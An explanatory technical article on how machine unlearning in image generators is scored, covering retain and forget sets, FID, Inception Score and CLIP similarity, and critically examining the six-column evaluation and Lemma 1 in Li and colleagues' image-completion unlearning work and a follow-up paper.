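# Scoring unlearning in image generators with paired retain and forget metrics: FID, Inception Score and CLIP similarity

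## Unlearning, the two test sets and the three scores

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures from random numbers, a written prompt or another picture. It learns from a large collection of images and can reproduce material from it, such as a private person's face, a living painter's style or a pornographic scene. Machine unlearning changes the trained generator so that it loses some chosen part of this material, without retraining it from scratch. Whoever does this has to check both that the generator has stopped producing the chosen material and that it still produces everything else as well as before.

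Research groups often use the same scores to check both what an image generator has retained and what it has forgotten. They take scores invented for judging generators in general, chiefly the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the Inception Score (IS) and CLIP similarity, and compute each one twice, once on material to keep and once on material to remove. They count a good value on the first together with a bad value on the second as successful unlearning. Whether they should depends on what the scores measure and on what forgetting means, which is less settled than one might expect.

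### Why anyone wants a generator to forget

Privacy law is one reason for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which lets them have their personal information removed. In *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out that deleting a photograph from a database is not enough, because a network trained on the photograph may have memorised it. They add that generators memorise more than classifiers do and can regenerate their training images. In *Generative Model Unlearning*, a survey of the field, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that a generator may also reveal a sensitive association without copying its training data, when a user prompts it with a paraphrase or a related cue.

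Copyright is another motive, and it usually concerns a style of painting more than any single picture. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) gives copyright protection as the reason for erasing an artistic style. Harmful content, such as violence and pornography, is also a motive. Li and colleagues mention both as uses for their method but concede that they tested it only on standard collections of photographs. This gap is common in the literature. Many experiments remove ordinary object classes, which are easy to count, although the motives for unlearning are legal and moral.

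The motives also require removing different things. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) first divides methods by whether they remove particular items or whole concepts. Someone who wants twelve photographs deleted can supply them, but nobody can list every image that carries a painter's style, so a request to remove a style has to start from a name or a description. Removing a style, object or person from a text-to-image generator is called concept erasure.

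### The retain set, the forget set and the retain-only model

The forget set holds the images, classes or prompts whose influence the researcher wants to remove. The retain set holds those on which the generator should work as before. In the formal definitions, the retain set is the rest of the training data.

Researchers also use "retain" and "forget" for the material they test the generator on after unlearning, which can differ from the training data. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses separate symbols for the forget data and the examples that test the forgetting. This is good practice because a test on the exact photographs in the forget set does not show what happens with other photographs of the same person.

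The retain set also has to be chosen carefully, since nobody can test "everything else". According to Feng and colleagues, unlearning most often removes too much from the material closest to the target. A generator that has lost one breed of dog is more likely to have trouble with other dogs than with bridges, so a retain set made up only of bridges would miss the damage. The experiments in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* therefore split retention in two. After a style is removed, one test covers the other styles and another covers objects.

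The usual ideal is for the generator to behave on the forget set as a retain-only model would. A retain-only model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so it cannot have kept anything from the forget set. On this view, unlearning succeeds if nobody could tell the unlearned generator from a retain-only model.

Sarwar and colleagues give the formal version. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the images), so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Write A for the training procedure, D for all the data, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning procedure. For every event E that one could observe in a model's weights or outputs, the definition requires

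P[A(D without F) in E] ≤ e^ε · P[U(A(D), D, F) in E] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. The numbers ε and δ state how much difference is tolerable. With both at zero, unlearning and retraining give exactly the same distribution of models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no event may be more than about 1.105 times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

Li and colleagues describe retraining as too expensive and too slow to keep up with users' requests. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) lists time, hardware and privacy restrictions as reasons why it is infeasible. Privacy restrictions may mean that the retain data are no longer available. An older scheme, SISA, reduces the amount of retraining by training separate models on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion affects only the models whose portions contained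 the deleted items. Li and colleagues note that if the forget set is spread over all the portions, every model needs retraining. Most methods for generators therefore adjust the existing weights instead, aiming to approximate the model that retraining on the retain data alone would produce.

Even where a retain-only model exists, it is a weaker standard than the definition suggests. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* gives three reasons: the retain data may contain information correlated with the forget data, the reference model depends on one particular training recipe, and other recipes could give equally valid retain-only models. Feng and colleagues go further and argue that equivalence to retraining is the wrong goal for generators. In their view, similar weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for suppressing the target, and the target may survive in neighbouring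 material. For example, a generator trained without any of a painter's works could still reproduce the painter's style because imitations stayed in the retain set, which would not satisfy a painter who wants the style gone. Feng and colleagues propose instead that the generator should avoid the target under every reasonable way of asking for it, while its other behaviour changes as little as possible.

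Their objection is strongest for styles and harmful content. It is much weaker for privacy requests, since a person who asks for deletion is more or less asking for the result they would have had if the photographs had never been in the data. A generator can also meet one standard and fail the other. If it returns grey static for every forget prompt, it has stopped producing the target, but it does not behave like a retain-only model, which would produce an ordinary picture based on what it learned from other data. An observer may even be able to tell from the static which prompts someone wanted removed.

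Since the retain-only model is usually missing, researchers look for evidence of unlearning in the generated images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes two types of tool for this. The first is a classifier or detector built for the target, such as a style classifier, nudity detector or celebrity recogniser. Researchers use it to calculate unlearn accuracy, the share of images from forget prompts that the classifier does not assign to the forgotten concept, and retain accuracy, the share of images from retain prompts that it assigns to the right concept. Both measures are only as reliable as the classifier. The second type is the general image score, which needs no detector for the target and works on almost any set of images.

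### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are generators trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* calls it the current standard for judging generator quality.

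Computing FID starts with Inception-v3, an image classifier that is separate from the generator and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One passes each image through Inception-v3 and records the 2,048 values at its last pooling layer, just before the classification, rather than the class it predicts. These values are the image's feature vector, and images with similar visible content tend to have similar vectors.

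A set of images thus becomes a cloud of points in 2,048-dimensional space. Heusel and colleagues summarise the cloud by its mean, the average value of each feature, and its covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. They do this for the real images and for 50,000 generated ones. Then they treat each cloud as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, and compute the distance between the two. They chose Gaussians because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so using it adds the least further assumption.

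With m₁ and C₁ for the mean and covariance of the real features, and m₂ and C₂ for those of the generated features, the formula is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two means across all features. In the second term, Tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. This term is zero when the two clouds have the same spread and correlations.

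One dimension is enough to see it work. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, gives the formula for two ordinary bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

(m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Suppose the real images have a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the generated images have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The means contribute (0 − 2)² = 4 and the spreads contribute (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the total is 4.25. The trace formula gives the same second term, 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. The full FID uses a matrix root because its 2,048 features vary together. If none of them did, it would be the sum of this calculation over all the features.

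Strictly, 4.25 is the square of the distance. Papers report the squared value under the name FID.

In the same example, a generator with mean −2 and standard deviation 1.5 also gets an FID of 4.25, because FID measures the size of the gap between two sets of images but not its direction. A large FID on a forget set is therefore compatible with pictures of some other object, with a blur, or with static. Wu explains that the formula gives the exact squared transport distance for two Gaussians (the least average squared distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other), but only a lower bound for arbitrary distributions. So two sets of images can have an FID of zero, because they share a mean and a covariance, and still differ in other respects.

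FID has no upper limit, so example values help in reading a score. Heusel and colleagues show faces from generators trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at FIDs from 500 down to 3. They also damaged real CelebA photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and randomly blackened or whitened pixels, and in one test they replaced a growing share of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with each increase in the damage. This is good evidence that FID measures image quality, although later work found distortions that it ranks badly. On the forget set, however, a higher FID is ambiguous, because blurred faces and absent faces both raise it.

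FID also requires enough images to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. This matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries and cannot have full rank with fewer than 2,049 images. Fifty thousand generated images are plenty, but a privacy request may cover only a few dozen photographs, which are too few for a full-rank matrix.

### Inception Score

The Inception Score is a year older than FID and needs no real images. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* to replace human judges, whose verdicts varied with how the task was set up. Judges given feedback on their mistakes became much better at spotting flaws and rated the same generators more harshly.

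Their score uses the part of the Inception network that FID throws away, the classification. For a generated image x, the network returns a probability for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This list is p(y|x), where y stands for the class. If the image shows one clear object, nearly all the probability sits on one class. Averaging the lists over all generated images gives p(y), the overall mix of classes, and if the generator produces many kinds of thing, this mix is spread widely. A good generator should therefore have a concentrated p(y|x) for each image and a broad p(y) overall. Salimans and colleagues measure the contrast with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

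IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where KL(p ‖ q) is the sum, over all classes, of p · ln(p/q). The exponential is there only to make the values easier to compare.

Take a generator that produces ten classes equally often. Whenever it makes an image, the network gives the right class a probability of 0.91 and each of the nine others 0.01. By symmetry the overall mix p(y) is 0.1 for each class. The KL divergence for any one image is then

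0.91 × ln(0.91/0.1) + 9 × 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.1) ≈ 2.010 − 0.207 = 1.802

and exp(1.802) is about 6.1. With perfect recognition the score would be exactly 10. One can read it loosely as the number of classes that the generator produces and the network can tell apart.

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the logarithm of the score has a familiar meaning. It is the mutual information between image and class, the amount by which seeing the image reduces one's uncertainty about its class:

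ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing an image, and H(y|x) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the example, H(y) is 2.303 and H(y|x) is 0.500, and the difference is again 1.802.

Seeing the image cannot increase the uncertainty on average, so the difference is at least 0 and IS is at least exp(0) = 1. Uncertainty over 1,000 classes is greatest when all are equally likely, where it equals ln 1,000, so IS is at most 1,000. Heusel and colleagues prove that a score computed from m images is also at most m. Salimans and colleagues advise using around 50,000 images because the score partly measures variety. The usual procedure divides the images into ten groups of 5,000, computes a score for each group, and reports the mean and standard deviation.

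The Inception Score on a forget set measures how many kinds of recognisable thing the images show, not whether the forgotten classes are among them. Suppose unlearning makes the ten-class generator replace each forgotten class with a different, unrelated class, and the network recognises the replacements just as well. The score is still 6.1, even though all ten forgotten classes are gone. If the generator instead produces the same sharp picture of a cat for every forget input, each p(y|x) equals p(y), the KL divergence is zero, and the score drops to 1, its minimum. Pure noise would also score about 1 if the network returned roughly the same probabilities for every noisy image.

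When Heusel and colleagues proposed FID, they similarly criticized the Inception Score for not using the real images. On their damaged photographs, FID rose while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. The score also depends on the network used to compute it, regardless of what the generator does.

### CLIP similarity: image against image, image against text

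CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in a common space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the cosine between the vectors of each correct pair and lowering it for the more than a billion incorrect combinations of an image with a text.

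The cosine measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Papers on unlearning use it in two ways, and tables often label both just "CLIP".

CLIP image similarity compares a picture with a picture:

CLIP image similarity = cos(vector of the generated image, vector of the real image)

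CLIP similarity suits image completion, where the generator fills in the missing part of a photograph and the true photograph is available for comparison. Li and colleagues, who use it this way, call it a "CLIP embedding distance", but the numbers they report are similarities, so higher means closer. Their values lie between about 0.5 and 1. Unlike FID, which compares whole collections, this score compares each generated image with its own original. CLIP was trained only to match images with texts, so its training did not directly determine what the cosine similarity between two images should be.

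The CLIP text score compares a picture with a piece of writing:

CLIP text score = cos(vector of the image, vector of the text)

This is the natural choice for generators that work from prompts, since there may be no single correct picture for a prompt. The best-known version comes from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, who define

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

The factor of 2.5 is based on the cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed between images and captions. None were negative, and most ranged from about 0 to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. The formal maximum is still 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes, but real image–caption pairs score far below it. Papers on text-to-image generators often multiply the cosine by 100 instead, which is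 also the upper limit that Radford and colleagues set on the scaling of cosines during CLIP's training.

A cosine of 0.30 between an image and its prompt can be printed as 0.30, 30 or 0.75. That is a fairly good match between an image and a text. Between two images, 0.30 would be far below anything in the tables of Li and colleagues, while 0.75 would be unremarkable. Readers therefore need to know which comparison a CLIP column contains and which scale it uses.

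Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to judge how well a caption fits a given photograph, whereas work on generators uses it to judge how well an image fits a given prompt. The evidence for the original use is solid. On one set of expert ratings, CLIPScore agreed with people better than older measures that rely on several human-written reference captions (a rank correlation of 51.2, against 44.9 for SPICE). Another test used 32,000 photographs, each paired with a true caption and a copy with one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher in 87.2 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. That is encouraging for detecting whether an erased object is gone from a picture, but the true caption failed to score higher in about one case in eight, even though the captions named the object outright.

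### Which way each score should point

On the retain set, the scores keep their ordinary meaning. FID should be low because the generator should still make images close to the real ones. IS should be high because the images should be recognisable and varied, and CLIP similarity should be high because they should match their originals or their prompts. In practice, evaluators compare each score with the model's score before unlearning, and smaller changes are better.

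For the forget set, Li and colleagues reverse which direction counts as better for every score, because of how they define forgetting. Informally, they say a generator has "truly unlearned" an image when it can no longer reconstruct it faithfully from a part. In their formal definition, they want the distribution of forget-set outputs to be far from the original model's. If forgetting means increasing that distance, FID should be as high as possible.

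The retain-only ideal does not lead to the same arrows. If a retain-only model has an FID of 40 on the forget set, an unlearned generator that scores 45 is closer to the ideal, on this measure, than one that scores 150, but the upward arrow favors the 150. Without a retain-only model for comparison, no one knows what FID to aim for. Each forget-side arrow in the table below is therefore a convention to be tested.

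| Score | What it compares | Usual scale | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | A set of generated images with a set of real images | 0 upwards, no maximum | Low | High |
| Inception Score | Generated images with one another, through a classifier | 1 to 1,000 | High | Low |
| CLIP image similarity | A generated image with a real image | About 0 to 1 | High | Low |
| CLIP text score | A generated image with a text | Cosine of about 0 to 0.4, often multiplied by 100 or by 2.5 | High | Low |

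## Unlearning in image completion: the six-column table

In image completion, the reversed arrows on the forget set date back to work that Li and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. Their results tables have six columns, which report each unlearning method's FID, Inception Score and CLIP image similarity on both the retain set and the forget set. Later papers have reused the six columns, and at least one repeats the theory behind them.

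In the main test, the generator receives a photograph with a square cut out of the middle. Li and colleagues consider the photograph unlearned when the generator can no longer fill the gap faithfully.

### The objective

Each generator has an encoder E, which turns the visible part of a photograph into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder D, which turns the code into a full picture. If x is the photograph and T(x) is the photograph with a hole in it, the output is D(E(T(x))).

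Li and colleagues compare P₀, the distribution of pictures that the generator produces before unlearning, with P, the distribution afterwards. They measure the difference with the KL divergence and make two demands:

- on the retain set, KL(P₀ ‖ P) should be as small as possible;
- on the forget set, KL(P₀ ‖ P) should be as large as possible.

Training minimises the retain divergence minus α times the forget divergence, where α is a positive weight. The aim is to lower the retain divergence and raise the forget divergence at the same time.

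They then replace the original model's outputs with the real photographs, assuming that a well-trained generator completes photographs almost perfectly. This fits their choice of scores, since FID and CLIP similarity both compare outputs with the real photographs. But the assumption holds much better for some of their generators than for others. Before any unlearning, one has an FID of 12.2 on the retain set, while another has 56.7 on the retain set and 84.1 on the forget set.

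The forget objective also has no upper bound, as an appendix to the paper shows. For any distribution of images, one can build a second distribution that gives zero probability to a region where some of those images lie. The divergence between the two then contains a term p · ln(p/0), which is infinite. Infinitely many distributions have this property, so the objective does not single out any one of them, and a loss that can grow to infinity makes training unstable.

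### Is noise the furthest target?

Li and colleagues deal with this by considering only outputs with the same mean and covariance as the forget images, assumed to be zero and Σ. In Lemma 1, they state that the Gaussian N(0, Σ) has the largest KL divergence from the forget images among these outputs. A picture drawn from this Gaussian is random static, which they therefore make the target for every forget image.

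The lemma is false as stated, as a one-dimensional example again shows. Let the "images" be single numbers spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives them mean 0 and variance 1. Their divergence from the standard bell curve is about 0.18, which would be the maximum if the lemma were true. Let the outputs be spread evenly over two bands, from −1.43 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to about 1.43. They also have mean 0 and variance 1, but they never fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where 29 per cent of the images lie, so the divergence of the images from the outputs is infinite. Forbidding exact zeros would not fix the lemma, because if the outputs landed in the gap one time in a million, the divergence would be finite but still above 3.3.

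An even quicker check is to suppose that the forget images follow the Gaussian themselves, so that their divergence from it is zero. By the lemma, every other distribution with the same mean and covariance would also have zero divergence from them, and so would be identical to the Gaussian.

The lemma cites a standard information theory textbook and seems to rely on the result that Heusel and colleagues used for FID, that the Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance. Among Gaussians, the one that matches the images' mean and covariance is the closest to them, and having the highest entropy does not make it the furthest distribution from anything. In the example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 has a divergence of 0.49, more than twice that of the matching Gaussian.

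Static is still a workable training target because the loss stays bounded, samples are easy to draw, and the result is clearly not a photograph. But the argument that it is the optimal target no longer holds. If static is only a convenient choice, then a scoring scheme that gives the best scores to generators that produce it is also only a convenient choice.

Li and colleagues also give privacy as a reason for matching the mean and covariance. They argue that when an output has the same statistics as the training images, it is hard to decide whether a picture belongs to the forget set. In their experiments, however, they replaced the covariance matrix Σ with the identity matrix, which treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 200,000 values, so Σ would have about 40 billion entries and take up around 144 gigabytes. They had also looked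 at three collections of small images and found most of the covariances close to zero. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the resulting static does not have the covariance of photographs, and anyone can tell it apart from an ordinary completion at a glance.

### Training the encoder alone

Nobody can readily compute a KL divergence between distributions of whole images, so Li and colleagues replace it with a distance between codes. Write E₀ for the original encoder, E for the one in training, x_r and x_f for a retain and a forget photograph, and n for a sample of Gaussian noise. The loss is the average of

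‖E(T(x_r)) − E₀(T(x_r))‖ + α · ‖E(T(x_f)) − E₀(T(n))‖

The first term keeps the code of each retain photograph where it was, and the second moves the code of each forget photograph towards the code that the original encoder gives to noise. Li and colleagues set α to 0.25 after testing values from 0.01 to 1 on only 500 images per set.

They connect this loss to the divergence by proving that smaller distances between codes raise a lower bound on mutual information. For the retain set, the argument is reasonable, given their assumption of perfect completion. For the forget set, it requires high mutual information between the noise and the generator's output. But in two of the three generators, the noise is freshly drawn, independently of the photograph paired with it, so the mutual information is zero whatever the encoder does. The loss instead pulls the codes of all forget photographs towards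 a typical code for noise.

The third generator is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in many steps. Its encoder receives the visible border and a partly noisy version of the whole photograph. For forget photographs, the target is the original encoder's output when given the same border and pure noise.

The method leaves the decoder unchanged, so unlearning takes little compute. It took about an hour on four GPUs for two of the generators and an hour and a half on eight GPUs for the diffusion model. However, the decoder's weights still contain whatever it learned about the forgotten classes, and someone who kept a copy of the original encoder could reconnect it to the decoder and restore the original model.

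### Generators, photographs and scoring networks

The diffusion model was trained on Places-365, a set of photographs of 365 classes of scene. Li and colleagues picked 50 classes at random to retain and another 50 to forget. They used 5,000 training photographs per class for unlearning and 100 validation photographs per class for testing, so the retain and forget test sets have 5,000 images each.

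The other two generators were trained on ImageNet. One is a VQ-GAN, which builds a picture from a fixed vocabulary of visual pieces. The other is a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing photographs with missing patches. For both, Li and colleagues chose 100 classes to retain and 100 to forget. They used 100 training photographs per class for unlearning and 50 validation photographs per class for testing, so each test set again has 5,000 photographs.

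The generators did not train on the validation photographs, yet the original diffusion model completes the forget photographs among them with an FID of 14.6, so it can fill a hole in a picture without having memorized it. The test therefore measures whether the generator can still complete a kind of scene. It does not show whether any individual training photograph has been removed from the weights, which is what a person making a privacy request would want to know.

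FID uses Inception-v3 for both ImageNet and Places-365. The Inception Score uses Inception-v3 for ImageNet but ResNet-50 for Places-365. This ResNet-50 classifies images into 365 scene types, so the highest possible score there is 365 rather than 1,000. CLIP similarity uses ViT-H-14, a large version of CLIP. The main text describes this score as comparing generated images with real ones, while an appendix mentions the outputs of the original and unlearned models. The table fits the main text's description. The MAE always gives the same output for the same input, so comparing the original MAE's outputs with themselves would give exactly 1, but the table lists 0.73.

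### What the six columns show

Li and colleagues compare their method with four others that they adapted from different tasks. These are the results for the diffusion model with a hole of 128 by 128 pixels:

| Method | Retain FID ↓ | Forget FID ↑ | Retain IS ↑ | Forget IS ↓ | Retain CLIP ↑ | Forget CLIP ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2 | 14.6 | 19.3 | 23.1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
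| Max Loss: raise the training error on forget photographs | 34.1 | 45.7 | 12.8 | 17.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Noisy Label: train the model to output noise for them | 14.7 | 36.9 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Retain Label: train it to output retain photographs for them | 23.1 | 104.7 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Random Encoder: move their codes towards raw noise | 15.3 | 30.6 | 18.7 | 19.4 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
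| Li and colleagues | 13.4 | 107.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Li and colleagues, with substitute retain photographs | 17.9 | 75.5 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The scheme works much as intended here. With the method of Li and colleagues, forget FID rises more than sevenfold, forget IS falls by more than half and forget CLIP similarity drops by 0.20, while the retain scores hardly change. In the paper's sample pictures, the holes are filled with static in the forget photographs and with plausible scenery in the retain photographs. This is strong evidence that the outputs have changed for the forget classes and not for the retain classes.

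Retain Label has almost the same forget scores (104.7, 12.3 and 0.69), but it trains the model towards ordinary photographs from the retain set, while the method of Li and colleagues trains it towards static. A reader could not tell from the forget columns which target was used. On the retain side, Retain Label does clearly more damage.

For the last row, Li and colleagues replaced the real retain photographs, which may no longer be available, with photographs from classes outside both sets. They call the loss of performance slight, which is fair for the VQ-GAN and the MAE but understates the loss for the diffusion model. Its retain FID rose by 5.7 instead of 1.2, and the increase in its forget FID was about a third smaller.

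They also tested whether the static might contain hidden traces of the forgotten photographs. They gave the original VQ-GAN the centres that the unlearned one had filled in and had it reconstruct the surroundings. For forget photographs, the FID of these reconstructions was 156.7, compared with 29.0 when the original model had filled in the centres. For retain photographs, it barely changed, from 36.1 to 36.7. This is good evidence that the outputs do not leak the photographs, at least not in a form that the original generator can read, but it does not show what remains in the weights.

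### Where the columns disagree

The agreement between the three forget scores weakens when the hole shrinks. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a hole of 64 by 64 pixels. For the diffusion model, their method changed the forget scores as follows:

| Forget score | 128-pixel hole, before → after | 64-pixel hole, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 14.6 → 107.9 | 6.0 → 39.8 |
| Inception Score | 23.1 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 10.7 |
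| CLIP image similarity | 0.89 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.88 |

FID still rises more than sixfold. The Inception Score falls by only 4 per cent, and the CLIP similarity is 0.88, the same as this generator achieved on the retain set with the larger hole before unlearning. A reader would conclude from FID alone that the model had forgotten these scenes, but from the Inception Score alone that almost nothing had happened.

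On the VQ-GAN with the 128-pixel hole, Max Loss beats the method of Li and colleagues in all three forget columns, with an FID of 115.2 against 83.4, an IS of 11.0 against 11.6 and a CLIP similarity of 0.55 against 0.60. It does worse on the retain set, with an FID of 16.9 against 15.0 (the original model had 14.4). Its FID is therefore about 32 points higher on the forget set and about 2 points higher on the retain set. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on why someone wants the material removed, and the six columns give no way to weigh forgetting against retention. Li and colleagues prefer their own method because it does well on all three generators, which is a sensible reason but doesn't show that it is better on the VQ-GAN.

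The MAE results are even odder. Max Loss ranks best at forgetting by CLIP similarity but worst by FID and IS. Its forget CLIP similarity is the lowest of any method (0.65), while it has the lowest forget FID of any unlearning method (112.6) and the highest forget IS (15.2). The other methods have CLIP similarities between 0.66 and 0.68, and the tables give no margins of error, so I would not put much weight on the CLIP ranking.

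### How much of the picture is the generator's own?

The size of the hole explains much of this, because with the smaller hole the evaluator supplies more than nine tenths of the picture. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, a 128-pixel square covers 25 per cent of the area and a 64-pixel square covers 6.25 per cent. The MAE uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, where the same squares cover about 33 and 8 per cent.

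This matters only if the scores cover the whole picture, including the border, and the paper never states this outright. The code might settle it, but a comment on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Li and colleagues described the repository as still private, pending a compliance review. The paper's description of the test with the two VQ-GANs suggests that the scores do cover the whole picture, because the test involves cutting the outer part off the first set of outputs. The scores also suggest this, because a similarity of 0.88 would be very surprising if CLIP compared only a square of static with the matching square of the real photograph.

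A smaller hole should make the original model's pictures easier to recognise, and for the MAE the retain IS does rise, from 23.0 to 50.8. But it falls from 19.3 to 10.3 for the diffusion model and from 19.4 to 15.1 for the VQ-GAN, although FID improves for both. If only the filled-in squares were scored, IS could fall because a small square shows less of the scene, but this would not easily explain the high CLIP similarities. The paper does not explain the falls, so the IS columns are the hardest to trust.

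Assuming the border counts, the small-hole results make sense. A beach with a small grey square of static in the middle is still recognisably a beach, so the classifier still assigns it to the right class and the Inception Score barely changes. CLIP compares two pictures that are identical over most of their area. FID changes more, probably because every forget picture has the same kind of flaw in the same place. This shifts all the feature vectors in a similar direction, and averaging over 5,000 pictures does not cancel the shift.

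### Four ways to fail at completion

Disagreement can also arise without a border, as when a generator replaces the whole picture. The table takes four things such a generator might produce on the forget set after unlearning and gives the direction each score would move from the original model's value.

| Output on the forget set | FID | Inception Score | CLIP image similarity | Is the forgotten material gone from the outputs? |
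|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static for every input | Up | Down, to about 1 | Down | Yes |
| A sharp picture of some other class, with a different replacement for each forgotten class | Up | About the same | Down | Yes |
| A blurred copy of the right picture | Up | Down | Down, perhaps only slightly | No |
| One correct picture, repeated for every input | Up | Down, to 1 | Down on average | No, one photograph comes out intact |

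FID rises in all four cases, though the reason may be least obvious for the repeated photograph. Its feature vectors have no spread, so the trace term in FID equals the full variance of the real images. FID also adds the photograph's distance from the average image. Averaged over all the photographs the generator might repeat, the two contributions are equal, so the expected FID is exactly twice the total variance of the real features.

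The Inception Score distinguishes sharp pictures of other classes from the remaining three outputs. But the downward arrow means that lower scores are better, so these pictures count as a failure to forget, even though they are the only output that leaves the generator both free of the forgotten classes and pleasant to use.

CLIP similarity comes closest to measuring whether the output resembles the particular photograph that it should have completed. For a blurred copy, the drop in similarity depends on the blur, and people who know a face may still recognise it long after the cosine has dropped. For the repeated photograph, the similarity is 1 for that photograph and low for the thousands of others, so the average hides the one case that matters.

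Blurred copies and a single repeated photograph can therefore move all three forget metrics in the desired direction, as static does. For someone who wants a private picture deleted, the repeated photograph could be the worst of the four outcomes, since the generator now outputs that picture for everyone. Looking at the outputs would reveal this immediately, as would reporting the highest CLIP similarity alongside the average.

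### What later papers kept and changed

In *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) keep the three types of generator, both photograph collections, the scoring networks and all six columns, and repeat Lemma 1. They object that a fixed weight α produces one compromise between forgetting and retaining, when different users might want different ones. They therefore minimise the change on the retain set while keeping the distance from noise on the forget set at or below ε. Raising ε permits less forgetting and should reduce the change on the retain set.

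In practice they first find the two ends of the range, one model that forgets as much as possible and another that changes the retain set as little as possible, and then choose values of ε in between. They prove that each resulting model is Pareto optimal, so no other model improves one goal without harming the other. The proof assumes convex objectives, which neural networks generally do not have, and they acknowledge that only weaker guarantees hold without convexity.

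Their results for the two ends of the range, with a centre crop that they describe as 50 per cent of the image, show how the scores respond:

| Generator | Version | Retain FID ↓ | Forget FID ↑ | Forget CLIP ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Original | 14.9 | 16.3 | 0.88 |
| MAE | Most forgetting | 68.5 | 154.6 | 0.69 |
| MAE | Least forgetting | 25.8 | 31.3 | 0.82 |
| VQ-GAN | Original | 18.2 | 21.8 | 0.78 |
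| VQ-GAN | Most forgetting | 26.4 | 139.2 | 0.46 |
| VQ-GAN | Least forgetting | 20.3 | 109.3 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion model | Original | 81.5 | 82.1 | 0.89 |
| Diffusion model | Most forgetting | 95.4 | 165.1 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | Least forgetting | 53.0 | 90.0 | 0.77 |

For the MAE, the control works over a wide range and affects all the scores. For the VQ-GAN, forget FID changes by 30 points across the control's range, but CLIP similarity changes by only 0.02, so the control has almost no effect by that measure. The MAE's retain FID more than quadruples at maximum forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with Feng, Li and colleagues' description of the damage to the retain set as minor at most.

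At the gentle end, the diffusion model's retain FID is 53.0, much better than the original model's 81.5. Extra training on the retain classes may have made the generator better at them. The downward arrow in the table means that a lower FID counts as better, but under Li and colleagues' definition, retain outputs should have the same distribution as before, so even an improvement is a departure from the goal.

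The two papers also show that an FID means little outside its own table. Both give the retain FID of an MAE before unlearning, measured on ImageNet photographs, but Li and colleagues report 56.7 with their larger hole, while Feng, Li and colleagues report 14.9.

In an appendix, Feng, Li and colleagues consider replacing private content with plausible background instead of noise. They call this a superficial form of unlearning that merely confuses what the model knows, and report from experience that aiming at noise may produce a more pronounced effect. This could be true of what happens inside the network. But their evidence is sample pictures and scores that rise with distance from the real photographs, and noise would score higher on that measure in any case.

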